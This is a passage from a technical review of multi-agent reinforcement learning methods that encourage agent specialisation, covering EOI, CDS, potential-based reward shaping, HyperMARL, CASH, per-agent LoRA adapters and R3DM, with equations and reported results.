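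Jiang and Lu argue that the entropy term helps even if the initial policies do not differ. In the two-room example, however, with a perfectly fitted classifier, the term would only amplify an existing difference. With their setting of $\beta_2=0.1$, it would widen the initial gap of 0.10 by only about a ninth, and if both agents split their time evenly, the classifier's best output would stay at 0.5. EOI nevertheless worked when all agents started with identical weights, probably because a neural network trained on limited samples also picks up chance differences.

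### Adding the bonus to MAAC and QMIX

Jiang and Lu combined EOI with two existing algorithms. One is MAAC, in which each agent has a policy network and a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. Since every agent has its own critic, the algorithm can train critic $i$ on $r+\alpha\,p(i\mid o_i)$.

The bonuses are harder to add to QMIX because it has no separate reward for each agent. EOI trains an additional network for each agent instead of adding the summed bonuses to the team's reward, because the sum would not show which part each agent had earned. This network, the intrinsic value function, takes the agent's observation and list of action values and predicts the discounted sum of the agent's future bonuses. EOI then trains the agent's value network both to reduce QMIX's usual error and to raise the predicted bonuses, with $\alpha$ setting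 the weight of the second objective.

Both algorithms learn repeatedly from stored experience. The classifier changes during training, so a bonus computed earlier may no longer reflect how recognisable an observation is. EOI therefore stores only the task rewards and recomputes the bonuses each time.

### Pac-Men and Windy Maze

The first test, Pac-Men, is a maze with four rooms around a centre, where four agents start. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 cells around it and can move or eat a dot. The team receives its reward, the total number of dots eaten, only after the last of 30 steps. Agents trained with plain QMIX or MAAC soon found the dots in the bottom room but then had trouble finding those in the other rooms. In QMIX's final policy, three of the four agents went to the same room.

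EOI without the regularisers did somewhat better. Adding either regulariser improved results further, and with both, each agent went to a different room and the team earned the most reward.

In Windy Maze, two agents start at the bottom of a T-shaped maze with a dot at each end of the bar. Wind pushes an agent to the right 40% of the time, whatever it does, so even a random agent often reaches the right-hand dot. The 15-step limit prevents one agent from eating both dots. QMIX and MAAC averaged a reward of 1. With EOI and its regularisers, both agents first learned to eat the right-hand dot, and then one switched to the left, where its bonus was higher. EOI without the regularisers hardly helped, because the maze is small and the wind made the two agents' paths similar.

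The order of events supports the feedback explanation. With the regularisers, the agents' bonuses rose sharply before the task reward did, as one would expect if differences in behaviour led to the higher reward. Results from a harder version of Pac-Men also support it. The team's reward in that version is the smallest number of dots eaten in any of the four rooms, so the team gets nothing until it has eaten dots in every room. QMIX learned this task slowly, and adding EOI sped up learning.

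Jiang and Lu gave each agent its own network in these grid worlds, so the results don't show whether a bonus can overcome parameter sharing. They used a shared network with agent IDs in two larger tasks, a battle between 20 agents and 12 enemies and a football game with 10 agents against 10 defenders. EOI produced more varied behaviour and higher rewards than the baselines in both, so a bonus can help a shared network too.

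EOI's classifier cannot tell agents apart if they all observe the full state, because their observations are then identical. If the observations include each agent's index, the classifier can identify agents from the index alone, and every agent receives the full bonus whatever it does. Jiang and Lu therefore withheld the indices from the classifier in the two larger tasks.

### Rewarding distinctive actions and outcomes

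EOI rewards agents for being in recognisable situations, but agents in the same situation can also divide the work by acting differently. CDS, the method of Li and colleagues, rewards both. It aims to maximise the mutual information between an agent's identity and its whole trajectory $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(\tau;id)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\tau\mid id)}{p(\tau)}\right].$$

A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions, so its probability is a product with one factor for each of them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

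$$\log\frac{p(\tau\mid id)}{p(\tau)}=\log\frac{p(o_0\mid id)}{p(o_0)}+\sum_t\log\frac{p(a_t\mid\tau_t,id)}{p(a_t\mid\tau_t)}+\sum_t\log\frac{p(o_{t+1}\mid\tau_t,a_t,id)}{p(o_{t+1}\mid\tau_t,a_t)}.$$

The first part concerns the initial observation, which the environment determines, so CDS ignores it. The sum over actions is large when an agent acts differently from a typical teammate with the same history. The sum over observations is large when knowing which agent acted helps predict what that agent will see next.

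CDS turns the action part into a reward by converting each agent's action values into probabilities and taking their KL divergence from the average probabilities over all agents. Suppose there are two agents and two actions, and after the same history one agent would choose the first action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, and each agent's divergence is 0.37. If both agents had the same probabilities, the divergence would be 0.

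For the observation part, CDS trains two networks to predict the next observation. One knows the agent's identity and the other doesn't. The full diversity reward is

$$r^I=\mathbb{E}_{id}\Big[\beta_2D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\beta_1Q(\cdot\mid\tau,id))\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tau)\big)+\beta_1\log q(o'\mid\tau,a,id)-\log p(o'\mid\tau,a)\Big],$$

where $o'$ is the next observation, $q$ is the prediction that uses the identity, and softmax is the function that converts action values into probabilities. CDS averages over the agents and adds the result, with a weight $\beta$, to the team reward. A CDS agent therefore shares in the bonus that its teammates' distinctiveness earns, whereas an EOI agent receives only its own.

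The setting $\beta_1$ has a further effect, which becomes visible if one rewrites the two terms that concern the next observation:

$$\beta_1\log q-\log p=\beta_1(\log q-\log p)+(\beta_1-1)\log p.$$

The first term on the right rewards identity, while the second does not depend on it. When $\beta_1$ is below 1, as in the football tasks (0.5), the second term rewards observations that are hard to predict, so it acts as a curiosity reward. When $\beta_1$ is above 1, as on the StarCraft map MMM2 (2.0), it rewards predictable observations. Part of CDS's bonus therefore encourages either exploration or caution, depending on which suits the task.

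### A private part for each agent

Li and colleagues doubted that agents with the same network could follow such a reward. They gave CDS agents a shared value function $Q^S$ and added a private one for each agent:

$$Q_i(a\mid\tau_i)=Q^S(a\mid\tau_i)+Q_i^I(a\mid\tau_i).$$

An L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of the private values, keeps them near zero unless they improve the result. The penalty is meant to make agents rely on shared knowledge and deviate from it only for a few important actions.

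In a Pac-Men maze with corridors of different lengths, Li and colleagues measured which of the two functions varied more from action to action. The private functions had more influence in the central room and the corridors, where the agents had to separate, while the shared function had more influence in the outer rooms, where every agent had to find dots.

Diversity rewards were meant to need no special structure, but this is only partly true of CDS. Each agent's private function is a single layer on top of a recurrent network that all agents share. This design is similar to ROMA's, except that CDS learns each agent's extra layer directly, without a role, and leaves it attached to that agent.

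### CDS on football and StarCraft

CDS uses the mixing network of QPLEX, a successor to QMIX that can represent more kinds of team value while still letting each agent choose its own best action. Li and colleagues compared CDS with QPLEX, QMIX, EOI and MAVEN (an exploration method) over five random seeds. In football, they used three attacking scenarios where the team received a reward only at the end, +100 for scoring and −1 otherwise. CDS did best in all three. In a typical attack, one player dribbled down the wing, another drew the defenders away, and a third received the cross and shot.

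On StarCraft, CDS beat every baseline on four super hard maps but was about level with them on two hard ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the two hard maps require agents to behave alike. On corridor, a super hard map where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, one Zealot lured most of the enemies away and died while its teammates defeated a smaller group, and then another Zealot did the same.

The lead on StarCraft depends on the strength of the baselines. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that QMIX, carefully tuned on each map and without any diversity reward, won 100% of battles on corridor and MMM2 and 93% on the other two super hard maps that Li and colleagues tested. These maps therefore don't require a diversity reward, although one may make them easier to learn with ordinary settings.

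Li and colleagues also removed parts of CDS on one football scenario, a difficult counterattack, and on corridor.

| Part removed | Football counterattack | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for distinctive actions | Smallest loss among the reward ablations | Smallest loss |
| Identity from the whole diversity reward | Noticeable loss | About as good as QPLEX |
| L1 penalty | About as good as MAVEN | About as good as QPLEX |
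| Private functions (agent ID as input instead) | Worse than QPLEX | Acceptable |

The football result in the last row counts against the strong claim for reward shaping. Agents with the diversity reward but no private functions did worse than agents with no diversity reward. The reward favoured differences between agents that the shared network could not produce well enough, at least in training. But the private functions were not sufficient either, since removing the whole diversity reward also lowered performance on the same task. On corridor, the reward worked reasonably well with a fully shared network, and EOI's results in its own football game suggest the same. Whether a diversity reward works without private functions seems to depend on the task.

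The bonus in the second row omits agent identity but still encourages varied trajectories. On corridor, CDS did no better than QPLEX with this bonus, so exploration alone does not explain CDS's advantage there. The L1 result shows that agents can also differ too much, because without the penalty they could learn almost everything separately.

### When the bonus changes the task

The main objection to diversity rewards is that agents maximise the shaped reward instead of the task reward. The problem is older than multi-agent learning. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate it with a bicycle that has to reach a goal at the end of a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the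 bicycle gets the most reward by repeating the two moves forever. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

A solution came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that the slides explain. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and add only the change in potential:

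$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position, a move forward earns 3 and a move back costs 3. Going back and forth gains nothing, and the bicycle again does best by riding to the goal. In general, the terms cancel along any path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

With the final potential set to 0, every path from the same start receives the same total added reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward can make a worse policy optimal.

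The guarantee extends to several agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the sets of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This includes poor equilibria, so shaping does not by itself move a team out of a bad division of labour.

EOI's bonus does not have this form. It pays an agent for every step in which the classifier recognises it and never takes the payment back. Suppose two agents each choose a room and stay there for 20 steps. The team earns 3 if both work in the left room and 2 if they work in different rooms. Agents that share a room have a recognition probability of 0.5 each, and agents in different rooms have a probability of 1. Without discounting, each agent's total is as follows:

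| Plan | Task reward | Total with $\alpha=0.05$ | Total with $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents in the left room | 3 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| One agent in each room | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The team should work together in this task. With the smaller $\alpha$, working together still yields the higher total reward after the bonus is added, but with the larger $\alpha$, splitting up yields more. Jiang and Lu used both values in their grid worlds, 0.05 with QMIX and 0.2 with MAAC. The effect also depends on episode length, because the agents receive the bonus at every step but the task reward only once.

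In *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a Pac-Men maze with the same conflict. One room has more dots than the others, too many for a single agent to eat in the 17 steps allowed. The best plan is therefore to send two agents to that room and leave another unattended. EOI's agents spread out over all four rooms. This fits the objection but does not prove it, because every agent started near the entrance of a different room and the other baselines, including one with no bonus, also missed the best plan.

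Jiang and Lu provide clearer evidence by testing different values of $\alpha$ in the original Pac-Men. When $\alpha$ was too large, the agents concentrated on being recognisable and collected less task reward, even though spreading out is the right plan in that maze. A bonus can therefore do harm without favouring the wrong division of labour.

*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), which concerns single robots trained to perform a task in varied ways, suggests how this might happen. The bonus depends on a classifier that has learned only from places the robot has already visited. When the robot tries something new, the classifier is less likely to recognise it and the bonus drops, so exploring lowers the robot's reward until it finds a success. A robot can also collect the bonus by reaching for several different wrong targets. Both problems could affect EOI, which encourages agents to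 return to familiar observations. CDS is less prone to the first problem when it is set to reward surprising observations.

### Can shaping keep the benefit without the distortion?

In the battle and football tasks, where being different did not always help the team, Jiang and Lu phased out the bonus by reducing $\alpha$ linearly to zero during training. The bonus separates the agents early on, and by the end they learn only from the task reward. In the two-room example, an agent alone in the right room would then have a reason to rejoin its teammate, because that would raise the team's reward from 2 to 3.

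This removes the bias from the final objective, but not necessarily from the final behaviour. If leaving a poor division of labour requires two agents to change at once, the team may keep it after the bonus is gone. The schedule also has to be set. Jiang and Lu suggest that an algorithm could instead adjust $\alpha$ according to its effect on the task reward.

Mai and colleagues' method, CoDiCon, does something similar with the whole bonus. A network ranks the agents at each step and gives them different bonuses, and CoDiCon trains this network to increase the task reward. Two of CoDiCon's agents did go to the full room in the unequal maze. The method also outperformed EOI and CDS in three football scenarios and on most of six StarCraft maps. The bonus could still mislead the agents, but training the network on the task reward can correct this.

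A designer can also convert the bonus into a potential-based one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to do this for arbitrary bonuses in tasks that end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the method lets the agent collect its bonuses and then subtracts the accumulated amount at the last step. In the two-room example, the totals would return to 3 and 2. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions, and EOI's bonus appears to meet this condition.

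One complication is that EOI recomputes old bonuses with its latest classifier, so it would have to recompute the final deduction the same way. Another is that an agent that has learned to anticipate the deduction no longer has a lasting reason to be different. The bonus would then work only by influencing what the agents try while still learning, as it does when $\alpha$ falls to zero.

*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the extra reward with a constraint on the agents' policy networks that keeps the team's diversity at exactly the chosen amount. The paper argues that bonuses such as those of EOI and CDS interfere with the task reward and may need extensive retuning for each new task. CDS's published settings support this, since the best weight for its bonus ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 across six StarCraft maps.

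*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) tested such control on a version of Pac-Men. Teams with enough enforced diversity learned faster and received more reward than identical agents, with or without agent IDs. Teams below a minimum level of diversity did not find all four food sources. Diversity therefore helped exploration without an extra reward for it, though someone still has to tune the amount.

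### Shaping by hand

Designers can also shape rewards without a classifier. In the cooking game Overcooked, they commonly give small rewards for useful intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in a pot. Agents given different intermediate rewards may learn different behaviour, though not always the behaviour the team needs.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tested who should receive such rewards in a kitchen where only one chef can supply ingredients. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for each step. When only the chef who performed the step received the credit, the team's return fell to 0.4, even though the total credit given to the team stayed the same. The supplier provided only 2.1 usable ingredients per episode, down from 13.8. EOI also rewards agents individually, but it offers every agent a bonus, so the comparison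 is only partial.

Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, used varied rewards to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. They chose ten sets of weights for six intermediate rewards and trained a separate population of agents with each set. From each population they took one agent that had learned to play well with the others, and these ten agents voted on each action. The rewards differ between populations, and the method does not assign jobs within a team.

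The test partners had trained with other, randomly chosen reward weights. In one kitchen, the best method of choosing the ten sets scored 131.4, compared with 67.4 for a vote among ten agents trained with the same reward and 20.6 for a single such agent. Much of the gain therefore came from voting, and varying the rewards roughly doubled the score. In the other two kitchens, the least varied selection, which favoured weights predicted to perform well, gave the best results. Variety still helped there, but only among rewards that led to competent play.

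## Parameters generated from an agent's identity, with no extra reward

HyperMARL generates each agent's parameters from the agent's identity and trains them on the ordinary task reward. It avoids the losses that ROMA adds to the task objective and the bonuses that EOI and CDS add, each of which needs a weight. Tessera and colleagues argue that shared networks struggle to specialise largely because the agent ID and the observation enter the network together. If so, changing where the ID enters could be enough for agents to specialise without inferred roles or a reward for being different.

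### How an ID leads to conflicting updates

Suppose the two cameras from Jiang and Lu's example share a very small network. It computes camera $i$'s preference for target 1 over target 2 as

$$s_i = w\cdot o + v_i,$$

where $w$ holds the shared weights on the observation $o$, and $v_i$ is the weight on camera $i$'s entry in the one-hot ID. Both cameras see the same thing, but camera 1 should chase target 1 and camera 2 should chase target 2. Camera 1's experience pushes the parameters $(w, v_1, v_2)$ in the direction $(o, 1, 0)$, and camera 2's pushes them in the direction $(-o, 0, -1)$.

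Cosine similarity measures how well two such directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

$$-\frac{\lVert o\rVert^2}{\lVert o\rVert^2+1}.$$

If the observation has three features, all equal to 1, the similarity is −0.75, so the two cameras' updates mostly cancel. If the network received only the ID, the update directions would be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the similarity would be 0.

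Tessera and colleagues measured this pattern in their Specialisation game, where a network that received only the agent's ID earned more reward than one that also received the observation. The ID alone isn't enough for most tasks, because agents have to react to what they see.

### Generating the whole policy

HyperMARL keeps both inputs but sends them to different networks:

1. Each agent has an embedding $e_i$, which is either its one-hot ID or a short vector that the system learns.
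2. A hypernetwork turns the embedding into all the weights of the agent's policy, $\theta_i=h_\psi(e_i)$. A second hypernetwork does the same for the agent's critic.
3. The generated policy takes in the agent's observation and chooses an action.
4. The learning algorithm's usual loss adjusts the hypernetworks and any learned embeddings.

Unlike in ROMA, the observation has no influence on the generated weights, which stay the same throughout an episode.

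The simplest hypernetwork is linear and takes a one-hot ID as input. Agent $i$'s parameters are then $\theta_i = W_i + b$, where only agent $i$ uses the row $W_i$ and all agents share $b$. In the camera example, the similarity between the two updates becomes −0.5 for any observation, because the updates still change $b$ in opposite directions but each also changes a separate row. Without $b$, the similarity would be 0, and the agents would have separate networks. The design resembles CDS's shared and private value functions, but it has no penalty on the private part and no diversity reward.

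The other version learns an embedding of between 4 and 64 numbers for each agent and passes it through one or more hidden layers. Agents share all of this hypernetwork's weights and differ only in their embeddings. The embeddings start at right angles to one another, which makes them as distinct as one-hot IDs. Tessera and colleagues scale the hypernetwork's initial weights so that the first policies it generates resemble normally initialised networks.

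### An identity factor and an observation factor

The argument for this design rests on the gradient, the direction in which training changes the hypernetwork's weights $\psi$ to raise the expected return $\mathcal{J}$. By the chain rule, it is a sum of products with one product per agent:

$$\nabla_\psi \mathcal{J}=\sum_i \underbrace{\nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)}_{\text{identity factor}}\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid \tau_i)\big]}_{\text{observation factor}}.$$

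$A$ is the advantage, or how much better the team's actions turned out than the critic predicted. The observation factor describes how agent $i$'s policy weights should change, averaged over that agent's experience. The identity factor converts this into changes to the hypernetwork.

Only the observation factor varies with the experience the agents collect. The identity factor depends on the embedding and the current hypernetwork, which are both fixed during an update. The algorithm can therefore average out the noise in each agent's experience before it combines the agents' contributions to the gradient. In an ordinary shared network, the ID and the observation pass through the same hidden units, so the gradient doesn't separate into these two factors.

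Keynan, Sarafian and Kraus (2021), in *Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks*, had made a similar case for single agents. They argued that joining different kinds of input into one vector can give poor gradient estimates and noisy learning steps. They improved performance on simulated locomotion tasks by using one input to generate the weights of the network that processes the other.

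In the Dispersion task, Tessera and colleagues found a lower average gradient variance in HyperMARL's policies than in a shared network with IDs. This measurement is better evidence of reduced noise than the formula is. A fixed factor can amplify noise as well as reduce it, and an ordinary shared network also averages over each agent's experience, so the formula does not prove that HyperMARL's updates are less noisy.

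### Results in 22 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with 2 to 30 agents, using at least five training runs per method. Most of the tests used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. Its multi-agent variants are IPPO, where each critic receives its agent's observations, and MAPPO, where the critic receives the full state.

In Dispersion, four agents have to collect four pieces of food, ideally one each. Separate networks learned the best policy, and HyperMARL matched them with either kind of hypernetwork. Shared networks with agent IDs did worse, even with twice the training or as many parameters as HyperMARL. On a million sampled observations, the action probabilities of HyperMARL's agents differed from one another about as much as those of agents with separate networks.

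In Navigation, two, four or eight agents move to assigned goals. Each agent observes all the goals, so it has to learn which is its own. HyperMARL generally matched or beat both shared and separate networks, whether the agents had the same goal, different goals or a mixture, and its lead was clearest with eight agents. With two or four agents, a shared network with IDs also did well, even when the goals differed. Tessera and colleagues think this is because agents in Navigation receive a reward for every bit of progress.

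HyperMARL also outperformed DiCo, the method that holds a team's diversity at a chosen level. However, the researchers had trouble finding good levels for teams of more than two agents, so DiCo may perform better than these results suggest.

These two tasks are easier in one respect than the problem that roles and diversity rewards are meant to solve. The published settings switch off the shared reward in both, so an agent that goes to the wrong place can learn this from its own reward. With a single team reward, it would first have to work out which agent made the mistake.

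The hardest control task divides a simulated humanoid robot among 17 agents. Among the methods with a shared policy network, only HyperMARL learned steadily, and it clearly outperformed MAPPO with a shared network. It performed about as well as MAPPO with separate networks, and about as well as HAPPO, which gives every agent its own policy and updates the agents one after another.

On four other robot tasks, HyperMARL performed about as well as Kaleidoscope, which learns a mask for each agent that switches off some of a shared network's weights. Kaleidoscope scored higher on one task (6,161 against 5,887) and HyperMARL on three, but the confidence intervals overlapped on all four. Kaleidoscope also uses five critics and a loss that encourages diversity, whereas HyperMARL used two critics and no such loss. Prism, by Kim and colleagues, also adds a diversity term, and gives each agent a smaller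 mask over a shared network's main components.

The comparison with the largest teams uses the coloured-landmark task of Christianos and colleagues. The main competing method, SePS, is also theirs. It groups similar agents before training and gives each group one network. The table shows the interquartile mean of the total reward, the average of the middle half of the results. Values closer to zero are better.

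| Team | HyperMARL | SePS | Separate networks | Shared network with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | −190.8 | −201.8 | −216.8 | −228.2 |
| 30 agents, 3 colours | −397.8 | −407.1 | −415.4 | −429.7 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, equal groups | −417.7 | −422.1 | −403.4 | −835.2 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, unequal groups | −389.5 | −411.6 | −410.8 | −780.5 |

The confidence intervals of the first three methods overlap in every row, so the table doesn't establish that HyperMARL is better than SePS or separate networks. Tessera and colleagues also tuned HyperMARL for each row but ran SePS with its original settings. A shared network with IDs clearly falls far behind once there are five colours, but HyperMARL, which also has only the ID to tell agents apart, does not.

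The last group of tests uses SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, to check whether HyperMARL can still learn uniform behaviour. Shared networks are the standard choice for SMAX, and HyperMARL reached similar final win rates to theirs on all the maps, but it was sensitive to the size of the embedding. In a battle with 20 agents, its best setting won 45% of the time with embeddings of 4 numbers but only 35% with embeddings of 64, compared with 42% for the shared network. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the best size may depend on how much diversity the task needs. If so, someone still has to choose an amount of diversity, though less directly than with DiCo.

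None of these tests included ROMA, EOI or CDS. Tessera and colleagues left out ROMA because earlier comparisons had found little practical advantage in it. They left out CDS because it existed only for off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience, although they did use such an algorithm for the Kaleidoscope comparison. An earlier study had also found CDS worse than ordinary networks. The results therefore show that a team can specialise without roles or diversity rewards, but not that it specialises better than a team that has them.

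### When the hypernetwork also sees the observation

In an ablation that comes closer to testing ROMA's design, Tessera and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the current observation along with the agent's embedding and changed nothing else. Performance dropped in both Dispersion and the 17-agent humanoid task. With this change, the identity factor in the gradient also varies with the agent's experience, so the two factors no longer separate. Removing the special initialisation seriously hurt performance only in the humanoid task.

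The result counts against ROMA's approach of generating weights from observations. But this approach also gives an agent new policy weights at every step, which could destabilise learning even if the gradient argument were wrong. ROMA limits this problem by generating only the last layer and penalising unpredictable roles. It also learns action values with QMIX, while these tests trained policies directly. The ablation is therefore a reason to doubt ROMA's design, but it doesn't show that ROMA has the same problem.

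*CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a method for mixed teams of robots, shows that a hypernetwork can work well even when its input includes observations. At every step, the hypernetwork generates the last part of each robot's network from that robot's observation and the capabilities of all the robots, such as speed and water capacity. The paper compares this with a shared network that receives the capabilities as ordinary inputs. After training with QMIX or MAPPO, the two had similar success rates on teams like those in training, but CASH did better on teams with unfamiliar capabilities. In a firefighting task, it succeeded 68% of the time with MAPPO, compared with 43% for the shared network.

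CASH's robots differ physically, so the hypernetwork receives useful information about which robot should do what. That may outweigh the drawback of changing the weights at every step. In *PC3D* (2026), a hypernetwork that adjusted the policy's last layer according to the agent's context remained competitive on one task but did clearly worse than a more constrained method on another. Whether observations help or harm a hypernetwork seems to depend on what else it receives and how freely it can change the policy.

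Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) tested both HyperMARL and CASH in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their version of Dispersion, CASH completed about half of the task, while HyperMARL's performance collapsed, as did that of an ordinary shared policy. This contradicts HyperMARL's original result, even though the team used the original code and, where available, the original settings. Some of the difference may arise because their framework is designed for continuous movement, whereas the original test used discrete actions. HyperMARL's success in Dispersion evidently doesn't extend to every version of the task.

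### How the embeddings changed

Tessera and colleagues also examined what the learned embeddings represented. They trained four agents in Navigation, once with a common goal and once with different goals, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the agents' embeddings. The average distance started at 1. With a common goal, it fell to 0.882, a statistically significant change. With different goals, it stayed close to its starting value, at 1.010.

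The embeddings of agents with the same job thus moved closer together without a loss like ROMA's. But they moved only slightly, from an angle of 90 degrees to about 83 (a distance of 0.882). Agents with the same job must therefore have behaved alike mainly because the hypernetwork turned rather different embeddings into similar policies. This means one can't infer a division of labour from the embeddings alone.

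### Fixed identities

HyperMARL's embeddings belong to particular agents, so a new agent has none. Büchi and colleagues therefore had to exclude it from their tests with changing team sizes. Ordinary one-hot IDs have the same drawback. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) notes that these IDs fix the size of the network's input, so the policy cannot transfer to a different number of agents. CASH avoids the problem because it describes robots by their capabilities.

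An agent's identity also stays the same when its job changes, so a HyperMARL soldier, unlike one in ROMA, keeps the same weights when it is wounded. It can still retreat, because its policy takes its health as input, but the hypernetwork can't group it with the wounded soldiers for a few steps and then with the healthy ones.

Büchi and colleagues built a task called Pressure Plate to test such changes. Three agents have to pass through a locked door. One holds down a plate while the others go through, and then one of those holds down a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow. HyperMARL, CASH, DiCo and a plain shared policy all failed, and only the researchers' own method succeeded. It also uses a hypernetwork, but it generates new adapter weights whenever an event occurs, such as the door opening, and keeps them fixed in between. When it generated weights only at the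 start, the last agent got stuck behind the door.

This supports the objection to fixed parameters, but the winning method had other advantages. Its hypernetwork receives every agent's observation even after training, and a designer has to specify in advance what counts as an event. The task also requires memory, because a single observation doesn't show which phase the team is in. Büchi and colleagues accept that a fixed policy with enough memory could in principle solve it. Changing the parameters is also not enough by itself, since CASH changes them at every step and failed too. They did not test ROMA.

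### Separate adapters for language-model agents

Researchers can give each agent in a team of language models its own parameters more directly. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, ran all agents on one frozen model with 2 to 4 billion parameters and gave each agent a private LoRA adapter. They used no hypernetwork, role description or diversity reward.

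In Cleanup, one of the three games, seven agents share a polluted river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and cleaning earns no reward by itself. The agents choose from a list of currently possible actions, such as eating a certain apple or cleaning a certain patch of dirt, and a conventional program works out the individual moves. Training compares the team's total reward across several episodes. All agents receive the same score for an episode, but each agent's adapter learns only from that agent's choices.

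The trained agents divided the work without being told to. Three ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one hardly moved. Mao and Perrault then removed parts of the method. The table gives averages over 20 test episodes with one of the models.

| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, private adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |
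| Menu, one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Free-form commands, private adapters | 59.70 | 0 | 91.74 |
| Menu, no training | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Single moves, private adapters | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one shared adapter, all seven agents in Cleanup made much the same choices. The reward rose briefly during training when everyone cleaned or everyone ate, then fell because nobody did the other job. In Commons Harvest, where all agents can do the same thing, sharing did little harm. The prompts that Mao and Perrault print identify the agent, so their shared version resembles a shared network with agent IDs. ExRole's agents behaved differently from one another with shared adapters, but their prompts described a job, whereas a number alone doesn't indicate to a language model what to do.

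*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a milder version of the same effect for a model that searches for information and one that writes the answer. A shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but separate adapters overtook it as the two jobs produced conflicting updates to the shared weights.

But private adapters alone were not enough. When agents in Cleanup had to write out their commands freely instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Mao and Perrault conclude that separate capacity is necessary but not sufficient. They think a short menu lets each adapter settle on a few distinct choices, while free-form commands spread the learning signal too thinly. The evidence for this is limited, because they trained each reduced version only once and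 checked the division into cleaners and eaters in a single training run. The full method's reward of 92.85 apples is more reliable because it is an average over five runs.

Private adapters don't lead to a useful division of labour in every task. In the Overcooked kitchen used for the table, either cook can make soup alone. One of the trained agents did nearly all the work, and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In a second kitchen, neither cook can finish a soup without ingredients or equipment from the other side. The trained pair averaged 7.57 deliveries there, and neither agent delivered anything on its own.

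## Roles and diversity rewards combined

HyperMARL uses neither inferred roles nor diversity rewards. Goel and colleagues' R3DM uses both, on the view that they serve different purposes. A role embedding describes an agent's part in the team, but the agent's network can ignore it, which was the concern with ROMA's decoder. A diversity reward changes what agents do, but EOI and CDS tie it to fixed identities, so two agents with the same job still get more reward for behaving differently. In R3DM, the embedding identifies the role, and the reward increases with the role's effect on what the agent does next.

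R3DM adds this reward to ACORM. It keeps ACORM's contrastive role embeddings and shared value network, and it has no role decoder. The shared network takes the agent's role and history as inputs. Goel and colleagues object that earlier role methods infer roles only from past behaviour, so two firefighting drones with similar first observations would take the same role and fly to the same fire.

### Information about the past and the future

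Let $\tau$ be an agent's history, $\tau'$ its next $k$ steps and $z$ its role embedding. R3DM aims for roles that carry information about both the history and the future. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$\mathrm{MI}(\tau,\tau';z)=\mathrm{MI}(\tau;z)+\mathrm{MI}(\tau';z\mid\tau).$$

The term $\mathrm{MI}(\tau;z)$ is large when an agent's past behaviour reveals its role. R3DM raises it with ACORM's contrastive loss. The term $\mathrm{MI}(\tau';z\mid\tau)$ is large when knowing the role helps predict what the agent will do and see next, beyond what its history reveals. The diversity reward is meant to raise this term.

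Goel and colleagues instead derive the same two terms as a lower bound on the mutual information between an agent's role and its future, given its history. Their proof uses several approximations, including one that treats the history as if it revealed nothing about the network's summary of that history. The chain rule gives the split into two terms exactly, so the objective makes sense even if the bound doesn't hold.

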